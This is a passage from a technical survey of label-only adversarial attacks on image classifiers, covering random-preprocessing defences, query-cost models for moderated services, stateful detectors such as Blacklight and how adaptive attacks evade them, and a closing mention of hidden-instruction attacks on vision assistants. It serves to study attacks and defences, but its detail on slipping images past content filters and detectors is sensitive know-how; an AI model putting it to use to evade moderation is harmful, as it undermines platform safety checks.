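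The defender can't drop the vote without losing robustness. In a separate test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random cropping gave a robust accuracy of 48.4% with voting and 26.4% without it. The second figure is lower than the 36.1% for the network with no random step.

Voting would help a label-only attacker too. In the earlier example with 30% false answers, a service that itself voted over 15 random versions would return a false label only 5% of the time. The attacker would get this error rate with one query instead of 15. Qin and colleagues make the same objection to defences that return majority predictions.

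### What carries over to hard labels

Some defences against score-based attacks do nothing when the attacker sees only labels. Javeri and colleagues propose one that adjusts the returned scores to mislead the attacker but never changes which category comes first. On a vision transformer, it reduced the Square Attack's success rate under an ℓ∞ limit from 97.9% to 33.8% with no loss of accuracy. A decision-based attack would receive the same labels as from the undefended network.

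*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) confirmed that AAA, an older defence of the same kind, did not protect two CIFAR-10 networks against decision-based attacks. Adding random noise to the image or to the network's intermediate results did help. But RayS, which uses only labels, was more effective than the score-based attacks, even against the defended networks.

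Ali and colleagues found the opposite, with the Square Attack doing better than decision-based attacks against random input defences. The results may differ because they adversarially trained all their networks. Either way, their robust accuracies for the Square Attack can't be used as figures for hard-label attacks.

### Attacks built for noisy labels

Ali and colleagues describe random cropping as an unexplored defence against query-based attacks. *PopSkipJump* had already attacked random cropping and resizing four years earlier, using hard labels. It also attacked random noise on the image and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

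The attack, also called PopSkipJump, changes HopSkipJump in three ways. First, it replaces the binary search with one that allows for false answers. The attacker keeps a probability distribution over where the label changes along the line, how abruptly it changes, and how often the system returns a false label regardless of position. After each answer, the attacker updates the distribution and chooses the next query where the answer should be most informative. The search stops when another query would save less than one probe in the next gradient estimate.

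The attacker uses the estimated noise level to calculate how many probes are needed to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a consistent system. The attacker also uses much larger probes. On networks without noise, HopSkipJump worked about equally well with probes several orders of magnitude larger than the default, so the attacker loses little by enlarging them.

The paper tested label noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by replacing a fixed share of the labels with others chosen at random. The table gives median distances as multiples of HopSkipJump's distance without noise, followed by the median number of queries.

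| Attack | No false labels | 5% false labels | 10% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.0 (12,844 queries) | 3.5 (13,333) | 6.0 (13,108) |
| HopSkipJump, vote of three | 1.0 (38,532) | 1.2 (42,009) | 2.2 (40,813) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.8 (27,560) | 25.5 (27,561) | 26.0 (27,551) |
| PopSkipJump | 1.0 (14,270) | 1.0 (17,856) | 1.1 (17,931) |

When one label in twenty is false, HopSkipJump's perturbation is 3.5 times as large as it is without noise. The Boundary Attack fails almost entirely, presumably because one false label can move it to the correctly classified side of the boundary and it has no search step to bring it back. Taking a majority vote over three answers did not help it. PopSkipJump needs about 25% more queries than it does without noise and ends at nearly the same distance from the original image.

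These false labels are easy for the attacker to handle because they are equally common everywhere and leave the boundary sharp. Random preprocessing blurs the boundary, so the labels become less reliable the closer the attacker gets to it. PopSkipJump still reached about the same distance per round as HopSkipJump did on the undefended network, for every type of randomness tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the random defences "offer almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

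This is true of the distance, but not of the number of queries. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries, and the paper acknowledges that noise can increase the number by orders of magnitude. The attack adapts to noise by making more queries, so it defeats the defence only if the attacker can make that many. An attacker limited to 5,000 queries would run out long before such an attack finished. Larger images would require even more queries, since the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image.

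HopSkipJump with repeated queries and majority votes needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distances, mainly because its default probes are tiny. With larger probes it needed far fewer queries, but still more than PopSkipJump.

The reported distances also make the attack look slightly stronger than it is. Each is the distance to the point where the correct and wrong labels are equally likely, so an image at that distance fools the system only about half the time. An attacker who needs to fool it reliably has to change the image more.

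Random preprocessing is a weaker defence against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If a filter draws new random noise for every upload and a picture has a 20% chance of being misclassified each time, the chance that at least one of ten uploads is misclassified is about 89%. A fixed filter would produce the same label all ten times. Randomness can therefore make an adversarial image harder to find but easier to use, unless the service detects repeated uploads of the same picture.

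## What queries cost against a monitored service

The experiments in the earlier sections treat all queries as equal, but on a live service some can have worse consequences for the attacker than others. The fee is usually the same for every query, about $0.0004 in the test on Tencent's service. A rate limit slows the attack by capping how many pictures an account can submit each day. On a content filter, an upload labeled "unsafe" may also count as a violation, and enough violations close the account.

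### Flagged queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attackers should count these violations separately. They call a query flagged if the classifier gives it a prohibited label, whatever the picture really shows. The cost of an attack is then

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one.

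The table gives the median number of queries that existing attacks on a ResNet-50 needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The original category of each ImageNet picture was treated as the prohibited one.

| Attack | Measure | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
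| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Shares of about half are to be expected, because random probes around a boundary point and binary search queries both land on the prohibited side about half the time.

### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor from the bottom up. An attacker can search for the decision boundary in the same way, starting at the mislabelled image and moving towards the original in small steps until the prohibited label returns. With 1,000 possible positions, this line search can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A binary search takes ten queries, about five of which are flagged.

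An attacker who can tolerate two flagged queries first takes about 32 large steps, then searches the last interval in small ones. This takes at most about 64 queries. An attack such as RayS can also stop searching as soon as a new direction is clearly better than the old one, often before any query is flagged.

Counting flagged queries also changes which gradient estimate is best. With a line search, each of OPT's full distance measurements, which had seemed wasteful next to the single-query tests of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, takes only one flagged query and gives much more information than a yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore put OPT's estimate into HopSkipJump.

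The table shows what these changes did on ImageNet, as multiples of each original attack's queries.

| Attack and search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, full line search, early stopping | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| RayS, two-stage search, early stopping | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| OPT, full line search | 0.14 | 352 |
| OPT, two-stage search | 0.24 | 4.6 |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's estimate, full line search | 0.64 | 1,419 |
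| HopSkipJump with OPT's estimate, two-stage search | 1.28 | 30 |

The two-stage version of RayS needs fewer flagged and unflagged queries, so it is better however the two are weighted. The trade-off is much worse for the ℓ2 attacks. HopSkipJump can avoid about a third of its flagged queries, but only by making over a thousand times as many unflagged ones. The two-stage search, which takes fewer queries than that, still increases both kinds relative to the original attack.

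The team also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. Because the detector accepted only 8-bit images, the attack couldn't measure improvements smaller than 1/255, and it needed larger changes than on the other models. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable, RayS took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The line-search version took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The paper reports that total queries increased by a factor of 1.21, but these counts give 1.38.

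The detector charged the same for every query, and the researchers lost no accounts over flagged content. They later estimated how many accounts an attacker would need under a published Meta policy that restricts an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who replaced each account once it was restricted would need about 25 accounts per image with RayS and 12 with the line-search version.

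### A worked cost model

Suppose that every query costs $0.001 and every flag costs an extra p dollars. Both prices are hypothetical, but the query counts come from the ImageNet test. Ordinary HopSkipJump makes 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. According to the published ratios, the full line-search version makes about 1,134,000 queries, with 611 flagged. The costs are

1.75 + 953p and 1,134 + 611p.

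They are equal when p = (1,134 − 1.75)/(953 − 611) ≈ $3.31.

| Price per flag | Ordinary HopSkipJump | Line-search version |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.75 | $1,134 |
| $1 | $955 | $1,745 |
| $3.31 | $3,156 | $3,156 |
| $10 | $9,532 | $7,244 |

If an account costs $20 to replace and lasts for seven flags, each flag costs $2.86 and the ordinary attack is cheaper than the line-search version. If the account costs $30, each flag costs $4.29 and the line-search version is cheaper. At either price, the attacker uses up 137 accounts per picture with the ordinary attack or 88 with the line-search version. The line-search version would also take more than 470 account-days at 2,400 uploads per account per day, the limit that X publishes for posts.

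Which version is cheaper changes when a flag costs about 3,300 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues put the threshold for their ℓ2 attacks at roughly 1,000, which looks too low for these counts. They guess from Meta's and X's rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either version could be cheaper. For RayS on the commercial detector, the line-search version is almost certainly cheaper. It saves 93 flags for 86 extra queries, so it costs less whenever a flag costs more than 0.92 times as much as a query.

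Inferring the preprocessing looks harder under the same model. On a filter with two labels, one image in every unstable pair has the prohibited label, so about half the queries should be flagged. Finding an arbitrary resize takes 632 queries on average, which would produce about 316 flags and use up about 45 accounts. On a service with many categories, the attacker could avoid these flags by building the pair from two harmless categories.

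### Attacks for any price ratio

Each unflagged query uses up much less of an account than a flagged one, but an attack can make enough of them to use up more accounts overall. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, criticize the line-search attacks for ignoring unflagged queries. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million of them for every 100 flagged queries. If an account lasts for ten flags or 2,400 posts, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The ratios from the earlier study imply only about 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, which would still take 77 accounts. An attacker who waits for the daily limit to reset would need fewer accounts.

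Their own method takes as input c, the cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one. It splits the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, rather than in half as a binary search does. At c = 1 it is a binary search, and as c grows it approaches a line search. At c = 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as their method.

The attacker also reduces the number of flagged queries during gradient estimation, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought hard to do. The attacker moves the centre of the random probes slightly into the wrong-label region, so fewer probes land on the prohibited side. Those that do are more informative and get more weight in the average.

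Most of the gains were small when a flagged query counted as two or five unflagged ones. When it counted as 1,000, with the total fixed at the equivalent of 250,000 unflagged queries, the two changes together roughly halved HopSkipJump's median distance, from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. The method assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the probes.

### How a service detects similar queries

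Flags punish queries on one side of the boundary. A service can also look for the attack itself, because an attacker who refines one picture has to submit many versions of it. In stateful detection, the service remembers past queries and handles each new one as follows:

1. Calculate a fingerprint, a short summary of the image.
2. Compare it with the stored fingerprints, and store it as well.
3. If it is too close to an earlier one, reject the query or ban the account. Otherwise return the label.

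*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by keeping a record of each account's queries, and argued that this record gives defenders a new advantage. A neural network computes a fingerprint of each query, and the service bans an account when a query's fingerprint is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours among that account's earlier queries. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts.

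Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, store the queries of all users together and reject matching queries instead of banning anyone. Their fingerprint has to be quick to compare, since a direct comparison of one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 out of 255, which erases most small changes.
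2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,479 such runs.
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash function, which gives the same number for the same run but an unpredictable one after any change. A secret value, the salt, stops outsiders from calculating these numbers themselves.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.

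Two images match if they share more than 25 of the 50 numbers. Suppose an attacker's change moves 100 pixel values to a different rounded level. Each value belongs to at most 50 runs, so at most 5,000 runs change, or 3.3% of the total. About 48 of the 50 numbers should stay the same.

On ImageNet, Blacklight matched 98.3% of HopSkipJump's queries and caught the attack after seven queries on average. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture of another category and moves slowly, so Blacklight took 48 queries to catch it and matched 94.9% of its queries. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected every matched query. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 system matched less than 2% of the queries, because it cleared its records after each detection and relied on the ban to end the attack. Attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases.

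Li and colleagues put storage at only about 2 GB for a million fingerprints, and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds. They suggest clearing the stored fingerprints about once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but the fastest attack in their CIFAR-10 test would have needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years.

### False alarms and label histories

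Li and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate queries matched. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly reject up to 1,000 of them. They tested on standard datasets of separate photographs, but real users also submit bursts of similar pictures, such as frames from a security camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 dataset pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks, two of which use the classifier's scores. The researchers chose the settings for the tuned version of Blacklight to give the best overall accuracy.

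| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives were camera stills. In a separate test of whole sequences, its default settings flagged all 100 camera sequences in the CIFAR-10 setup and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet setup. A share of 42% would be intolerable on most services, but it depends on the mix of images, and few services receive so many video frames.

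The two-phase method first groups similar queries, then examines the history of the classifier's score for the category of each group's first image. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift or follow a pattern. The Ljung–Box test measures whether each score is related to the previous ones. The service doesn't have to reveal the scores, so the test also works when the attacker receives only labels. The test flagged none of the camera sequences, though a slowly changing scene, such as a sunset, might also produce a pattern.

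The second phase needs at least 15 similar queries. On average, the method identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It used at most 7.5 MB for its records of image fragments and 17.9 MB for the scores. These figures aren't comparable with Blacklight's 2 GB for a million queries because the method kept only a limited number of recent groups. Processing about 30,000 queries on an ordinary processor took 1.0 minute for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 minutes for ImageNet.

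Lee and colleagues also point out a weakness in fast similarity measures. A defender wants to know whether two pictures share a nearly identical region, but checking every pair of regions takes too long. Matching hashes is faster, but some pairs of pictures look alike to a person while sharing almost no hashes. The researchers built such pairs and got a modified Boundary Attack past Blacklight. Their own method makes the rounding partly random, which makes these failures harder to find.

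### Attacks that adapt to the detector

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues had already found a more general problem. An attacker can use every rejection to learn something about which queries the detector treats as similar. They used this feedback to adjust six existing attacks, assuming the attacker did not know which defence the service used. The table gives results for the four label-only attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 queries. The average number of queries in successful attacks is in brackets. PIHA is a defence similar to Blacklight, and SurFree is an attack that searches at random without estimating gradients.

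| Adapted attack | Goal | Success against Blacklight | Success against PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 50% (27,620) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | Targeted | 50% (37,924) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | Untargeted | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) |

None of these attacks succeeded without the adjustment. Changing Blacklight's settings didn't stop the adapted versions. Ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against the 2019 defence, which bans accounts, using 2 to 21 accounts per image.

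Stateful detection does not prevent attacks, but it can still make them harder to carry out. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra queries at only $1 to $18, but that figure covers only API fees. If half of the 27,620 queries in an adapted HopSkipJump attack were flagged, as in the tests without a detector, a moderated platform would record almost 14,000 violations. SurFree's 1,006 queries would be a much smaller obstacle.

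A defender could treat less similar pictures as matches, but this would also reject more legitimate users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of fingerprints and analyses how the trade-off with false positives affects an attack's progress.

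The two-phase method is meant to ease this trade-off. Its first phase can flag more broadly because the score histories remove many false alarms later. Lee and colleagues tested the first phase alone against adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Neither succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of 20 images per dataset. By contrast, they report success rates of 35% and 55% against default or tuned Blacklight on ImageNet.

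This is encouraging but weak evidence. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. The adapted attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, since they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for the Boundary Attack. The test left out SurFree, the most successful label-only attack against Blacklight on ImageNet, and any attacker who tries to disguise the score history.

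Reducing flags can make an attack easier to detect. A line search triggers fewer flags by submitting a long series of nearly identical images, the pattern that stateful detectors are designed to catch. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include these detectors in their cost measure, and nobody seems to have tested the line-search attacks against one.

### Fingerprints before or after preprocessing

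The Blacklight experiments used images already at the classifier's input size, so they don't show where in a longer pipeline a service should take the fingerprint. The answer below is inferred from how the fingerprints and the preprocessing work, not measured.

A detector placed before preprocessing compares the uploads x, while one placed after it compares t(x), which can be the same for very different uploads. How much the placement matters depends on the preprocessing step. With a crop from 256 to 224 pixels, about 71% of the runs in Blacklight's flattened image lie entirely inside the crop. Two uploads that match there should therefore share roughly 35 of the 50 numbers in their fingerprints, enough for a match, even if their margins have nothing in common.

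Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels is different because the system keeps only about 5% of the pixels. Nearly every run of 50 values includes some that the system ignores, so two uploads could share almost no hashes even though the classifier receives the same image from both. Fingerprints of the resized images would match exactly and require about one twenty-first as many hashes.

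Shrinking removes detail that distinguishes legitimate pictures from one another, so false positives might rise, and a service would have to set its matching threshold using processed images. Random preprocessing should come after the fingerprint is taken, because if the system first shifts or rotates each upload at random, even two identical uploads may no longer match. A service that combines the two defences should probably apply its fixed steps first, then take the fingerprint, and add the randomness last.

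## How benchmark tests differ from live services

Researchers usually test decision-based attacks on networks they run themselves. Label-only tests on commercial services are rarer and smaller, and two of them seem to conflict. In 2017 a commercial service proved much harder to fool than a standard network, but in 2026 an attack succeeded more often on four commercial services than on a standard network.

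### Early tests on Clarifai, Google and Face++

In the paper that introduced the Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues tested it on two models from the company Clarifai. One recognizes more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores as well as names, but the researchers passed only the highest-scoring name to the attack. They counted an image as adversarial if the service returned a different brand or person, or none.

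The researchers selected photographs that Clarifai identified correctly, cropped them to a square and resized them to 100 by 100 pixels. They show five results for each model and do not report the number of queries. For most pictures, the mean squared change per pixel value was between 0.001 and 0.01, which left slightly noticeable noise in some. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change was 8 to 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and the ℓ2 distance was 5.5 to 17.

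On VGG-19, which the researchers ran themselves, the median squared change was 0.00000029. The typical change on Clarifai was about 60 to 190 times larger, although a few logos, such as those of Shell and SAP, needed changes about as small as those on standard networks. Clarifai's networks may have been more robust, the attack may have stopped earlier, or the service's preprocessing may have erased part of each change, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

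Two other early tests gave the attacker different information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas et al., 2018) got Google Cloud Vision to label a picture of skiers as "dog". The attack used the scores the service returned for its top labels, so it wasn't label-only. QEBA tested its attack on Face++, a service that compares two photographs of faces, and turned the service's similarity score into a yes-or-no answer on whether they showed the same person. This is closer to attacking a two-label filter than to attacking a classifier with a thousand categories.

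A single successful attack on a live service disproves the claim that hiding the network and its scores makes the service safe, but a few examples can't establish a success rate. If an attack succeeded on five out of five randomly chosen pictures, the true rate could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. Even that limit doesn't apply to the Clarifai pictures, because they weren't a random sample.

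### Four commercial services in 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested DPAttack and ADBA on image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, using random images from ImageNet's validation set. The attacks were untargeted and limited how much any pixel value could change. The table gives success rates for ADBA and for the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size during the attack, with the average number of queries in successful attacks in brackets.

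| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

These services look easier to fool than a bare ResNet-50. With at most 50 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of images, and its successful attacks took 23 queries on average.

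The services' labels may explain part of the difference. ImageNet has a fixed list of a thousand categories, while a general labelling service may have several names that fit the same picture, such as "dog", "pet" and "snout". If a slight change to the picture moves "pet" above "dog", the top label changes, but a person wouldn't call the new label a mistake. A content filter with two labels has no such easy alternatives.

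The query counts also suggest that the tests on live services mostly measured how well DPAttack's starting direction works. With a limit of 0.1, the average successful attack ended after 16 queries, about as many as it takes to choose the block size. Another version of DPAttack, with a fixed block size, needed a median of only 4 queries on Imagga at that limit. In both cases, the rest of the search had hardly begun. A useful control would be to add random coarse noise of the same strength to each picture and count how often the top label changes.

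The size of the allowed change matters too. On a 224 by 224 image, changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4. In the Tencent test by Gao and colleagues, the limit was 2.0 after adjusting for image size, and the attack using SNS took 3,000 queries to succeed on about half the pictures. The query counts in the two Tencent tests differ by a factor of more than 100, but the tasks were very different.

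The 2017 and 2026 results are compatible because the attacks had different goals. The Boundary Attack was designed to make the change to the image as small as possible, while DPAttack only had to keep it within a fairly generous limit. Together, the results show that no single conversion factor can turn a benchmark result into a prediction for a live service.

### What recent attack papers test

The table compares the experiments behind four attacks from 2025 and 2026, which are examples rather than a survey of the field. DPAttack comes from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, and ARS-OPT comes from *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Prior-OPT comes from Ma and colleagues, and GuidedRay from Yuan and colleagues. In the table, d is the number of pixel values in an image.

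| | DPAttack | ARS-OPT | Prior-OPT | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | More than 15, including ResNet-50, vision transformers and a CLIP model | Inception-v4, Swin Transformer and CLIP | Eight ImageNet networks, both convolutional and transformer | ResNet-50 on CIFAR, DenseNet-121 on ImageNet |
| Input size, pixels per side | 32 for CIFAR-10; an appendix lists the others | 299, or 224 for Swin; 32 for CIFAR-10 | 299 or 224; 32 for CIFAR-10 | 224; 32 for CIFAR |
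| Image format in the attack's definition | Array of real numbers | Array of real numbers from 0 to 1 | Array of real numbers from 0 to 1 | Array of real numbers, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Preprocessing in the attack's definition | None | None | None | None |
| Images per test | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, one trial each |
| Query budget | 5 to 5,000 on ResNet-50, up to 40,000 on CLIP | Up to 10,000 untargeted, 20,000 targeted | Up to 10,000 untargeted, 20,000 targeted | 500 to 5,000 |
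| Success measure | Share of images within an ℓ∞ limit, usually 0.05 | Average ℓ2 distance; share below √(0.001·d) | Average ℓ2 distance; share below √(0.001·d) | Share within an ℓ∞ limit; for targeted attacks, 0.03 on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet |
| Live test | Four labelling services | None in the main experiments | None in the main experiments | None in the main experiments |

All four papers define the classifier as a function that acts directly on the attacker's array. Resizing the test pictures to 224 or 299 pixels beforehand doesn't change this, because the attack then starts from the resized picture. Someone attacking a live service, by contrast, has to change the picture before the service resizes it.

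Live services often motivate this research. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* cites cloud vision services and biometric recognition as systems that often reveal only their final decision. In its experiments, the attacker also sees only the final decision, but the images do not go through the processing that a live service applies to an upload.

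Researchers also tend to test a service's other defences separately from preprocessing. DPAttack, for example, was tested against the Blacklight detector in front of a vision transformer, with at most 100 queries per image. The standard version, which chooses the block size during the attack, triggered the detector on 76.5% of images and succeeded on 24.5%. Adding random noise to each query reduced the detection rate to zero and raised the success rate to 43%, because the noise makes successive queries different enough that their fingerprints no longer match. Rounding or compression might weaken the noise before Blacklight calculates the fingerprint, depending on where the service places the detector, but this test didn't combine Blacklight with preprocessing.

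### A change that disappears in the saved file

Benchmark tests that pass images as arrays of real numbers leave out the rounding that occurs when an attacker saves an image in an 8-bit format. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change to a value already on an 8-bit level survives rounding only if it is larger than half a step, which is 1/510 or about 0.002.

Saving an attacked image to an 8-bit file can erase the change or nearly double it. Suppose an attack adds 0.001 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image whose values are all on 8-bit levels. The distance in the array is 0.39, but the saved file is identical to the original. If the attack adds 0.002 instead, every value moves just over halfway to the next level and rounds up, so the distance is 0.78 in the array but 1.52 in the file.

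Some published attacks change an image so little that saving it with 8-bit values would undo most of the change. In their comparison with white-box attacks, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared change of 0.0000001 for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50. This corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003, less than a tenth of an 8-bit level. However the attack distributes a change of this size, it can move at most 2.6% of the values by half a level or more. If the original values are on 8-bit levels, saving the image would therefore round at least 97% of them back to their original values. The result is good evidence about the network's decision boundary, but it doesn't show that a user could upload an image with so small a change.

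Larger changes mostly survive rounding, but the label can still change back. ARS-OPT-S ended untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 at an average distance of 3.9, or a typical change of about two levels per pixel value. Rounding such an image would move it by about 0.6. If the image lies almost exactly on the decision boundary and the rounding errors are unrelated to the gradient, rounding has roughly an even chance of restoring the original label.

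Moving the image 0.01 further into the wrong-label region before saving should normally fix this, because in so many dimensions a random shift of 0.6 typically moves the image only about 0.001 toward the boundary. But researchers won't discover that they need this margin unless they query the saved file.

Attacks that change every value by the same amount, such as RayS and DPAttack, suit image files better. A limit of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, so an attacker can move every value by 12 whole levels. Each direction also contains at most 256 different saved images, including the original, so a binary search needs at most eight queries. Any further queries would resubmit the same files.

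### The case for testing bare networks

Cost is one reason to test attacks on bare networks. Ma and colleagues' table for Inception-v4 compares 19 versions of untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures, with up to 10,000 queries per picture, or up to 10 million per version. At the price Gao and colleagues paid Tencent, each version would cost up to about $3,900 and the whole comparison up to about $75,000, for a single network and without any targeted attacks. The live tests of DPAttack included only one rival attack because of the cost of queries.

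Live tests also involve other people's systems. The researchers who tested DPAttack used registered accounts, paid the required fees and kept the number of queries low. They acknowledge that such tests may technically violate a provider's terms of service, and they planned to notify the providers. Researchers don't need these precautions when they test a network on their own computer, so they can run much larger tests there.

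Testing on bare networks also gives researchers more control. Yuan and colleagues tested whether GuidedRay beat RayS only because GuidedRay had a sample picture of the target category. They gave RayS a starting direction from the same picture, which improved its results only modestly on CIFAR-100. Most of GuidedRay's advantage therefore came from trying varied directions. On a commercial service, an unannounced update between the two runs could have spoiled the comparison.

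Researchers with full access to the network can also calculate the true gradient and check how closely an attack approximates it. The DPAttack paper did this for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the new search method made the approximation closer. Researchers testing a service that returns only labels could see that the attack worked better, but they couldn't confirm that a closer approximation was the reason.

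Benchmark tests are most useful when everyone uses the same settings. BlackboxBench, a 2023 benchmark, runs many black-box attacks in one shared codebase, which reduces differences caused by separate implementations. That makes it easier to tell which algorithm is better, but the ranking applies only to the kind of system tested.

Attack results can differ greatly even between two networks without preprocessing. In tests by Ma and colleagues, untargeted HopSkipJump reached an average distance of 5.6 on one vision transformer after 10,000 queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports 10.6 for the same attack on Swin, another transformer with the same input size. This difference is larger than the one caused by 8-bit rounding in experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues.

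Training can matter even more. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay's success rate fell from 81% to 5.7% when the network had been adversarially trained. An outsider usually doesn't know how a commercial network was trained, so adding realistic preprocessing to a benchmark removes only one source of uncertainty.

### What critics of these evaluations add

In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks according to what the attacker has, and they classify attacks by the target's feedback, whether the attacker can query it repeatedly, and what other data or models the attacker can use. They adapted a score-based attack to a setting where the target returns only its top few scores, and it still did worse than label-only attacks. More information therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if researchers lack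 good methods for using it.

Recent papers differ in how they treat substitute models. Ma and colleagues compare Prior-OPT, which uses them, with attacks that don't. Yuan and colleagues leave Prior-OPT out of their comparison because GuidedRay uses no substitute model. Both choices are reasonable, since the first comparison shows how much a substitute model can help and the second shows which attack makes better use of the same resources. To predict an attack on a particular service, a reader has to know which resources a real attacker could get.

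*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) objects more broadly that research concentrates on sophisticated optimization, while real attackers often use simple, low-effort methods. In one of its case studies, attackers used simple visual changes to try to evade a phishing detector that examines pictures of web pages.

The size of the change isn't always the right measure of an attack on a content filter. Someone who wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter may not mind an obvious blur or a coloured border, as long as people can still see what the picture shows. This person may not need an attack that takes 5,000 queries to make the change invisible. Small changes matter more when a person also checks the image, or when the attacker needs it to look untouched.

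A useful compromise is to build a complete pipeline locally, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, and change only the preprocessing between tests. Researchers can run thousands of attacks this way, then use a small live test to check whether the results hold on a system they don't control.

### Vision-language services

Most recent attacks on vision-language models have not been tested on live services in this way. DPAttack and ARS-OPT were both tested on CLIP used as an ordinary classifier, where it compares a picture with a fixed list of category names and the attacker sees only the best match. On ObjectNet, a dataset of everyday objects, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000. The live test of DPAttack covered labelling services, not assistants that answer questions about pictures.

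Trail of Bits and others demonstrated attacks on commercial assistants, but these aimed to make the model read hidden instructions. Hu and colleagues used models' text answers to infer how the models resize and divide images. Neither result gives the number of queries an attacker would need to move an image across a decision boundary.

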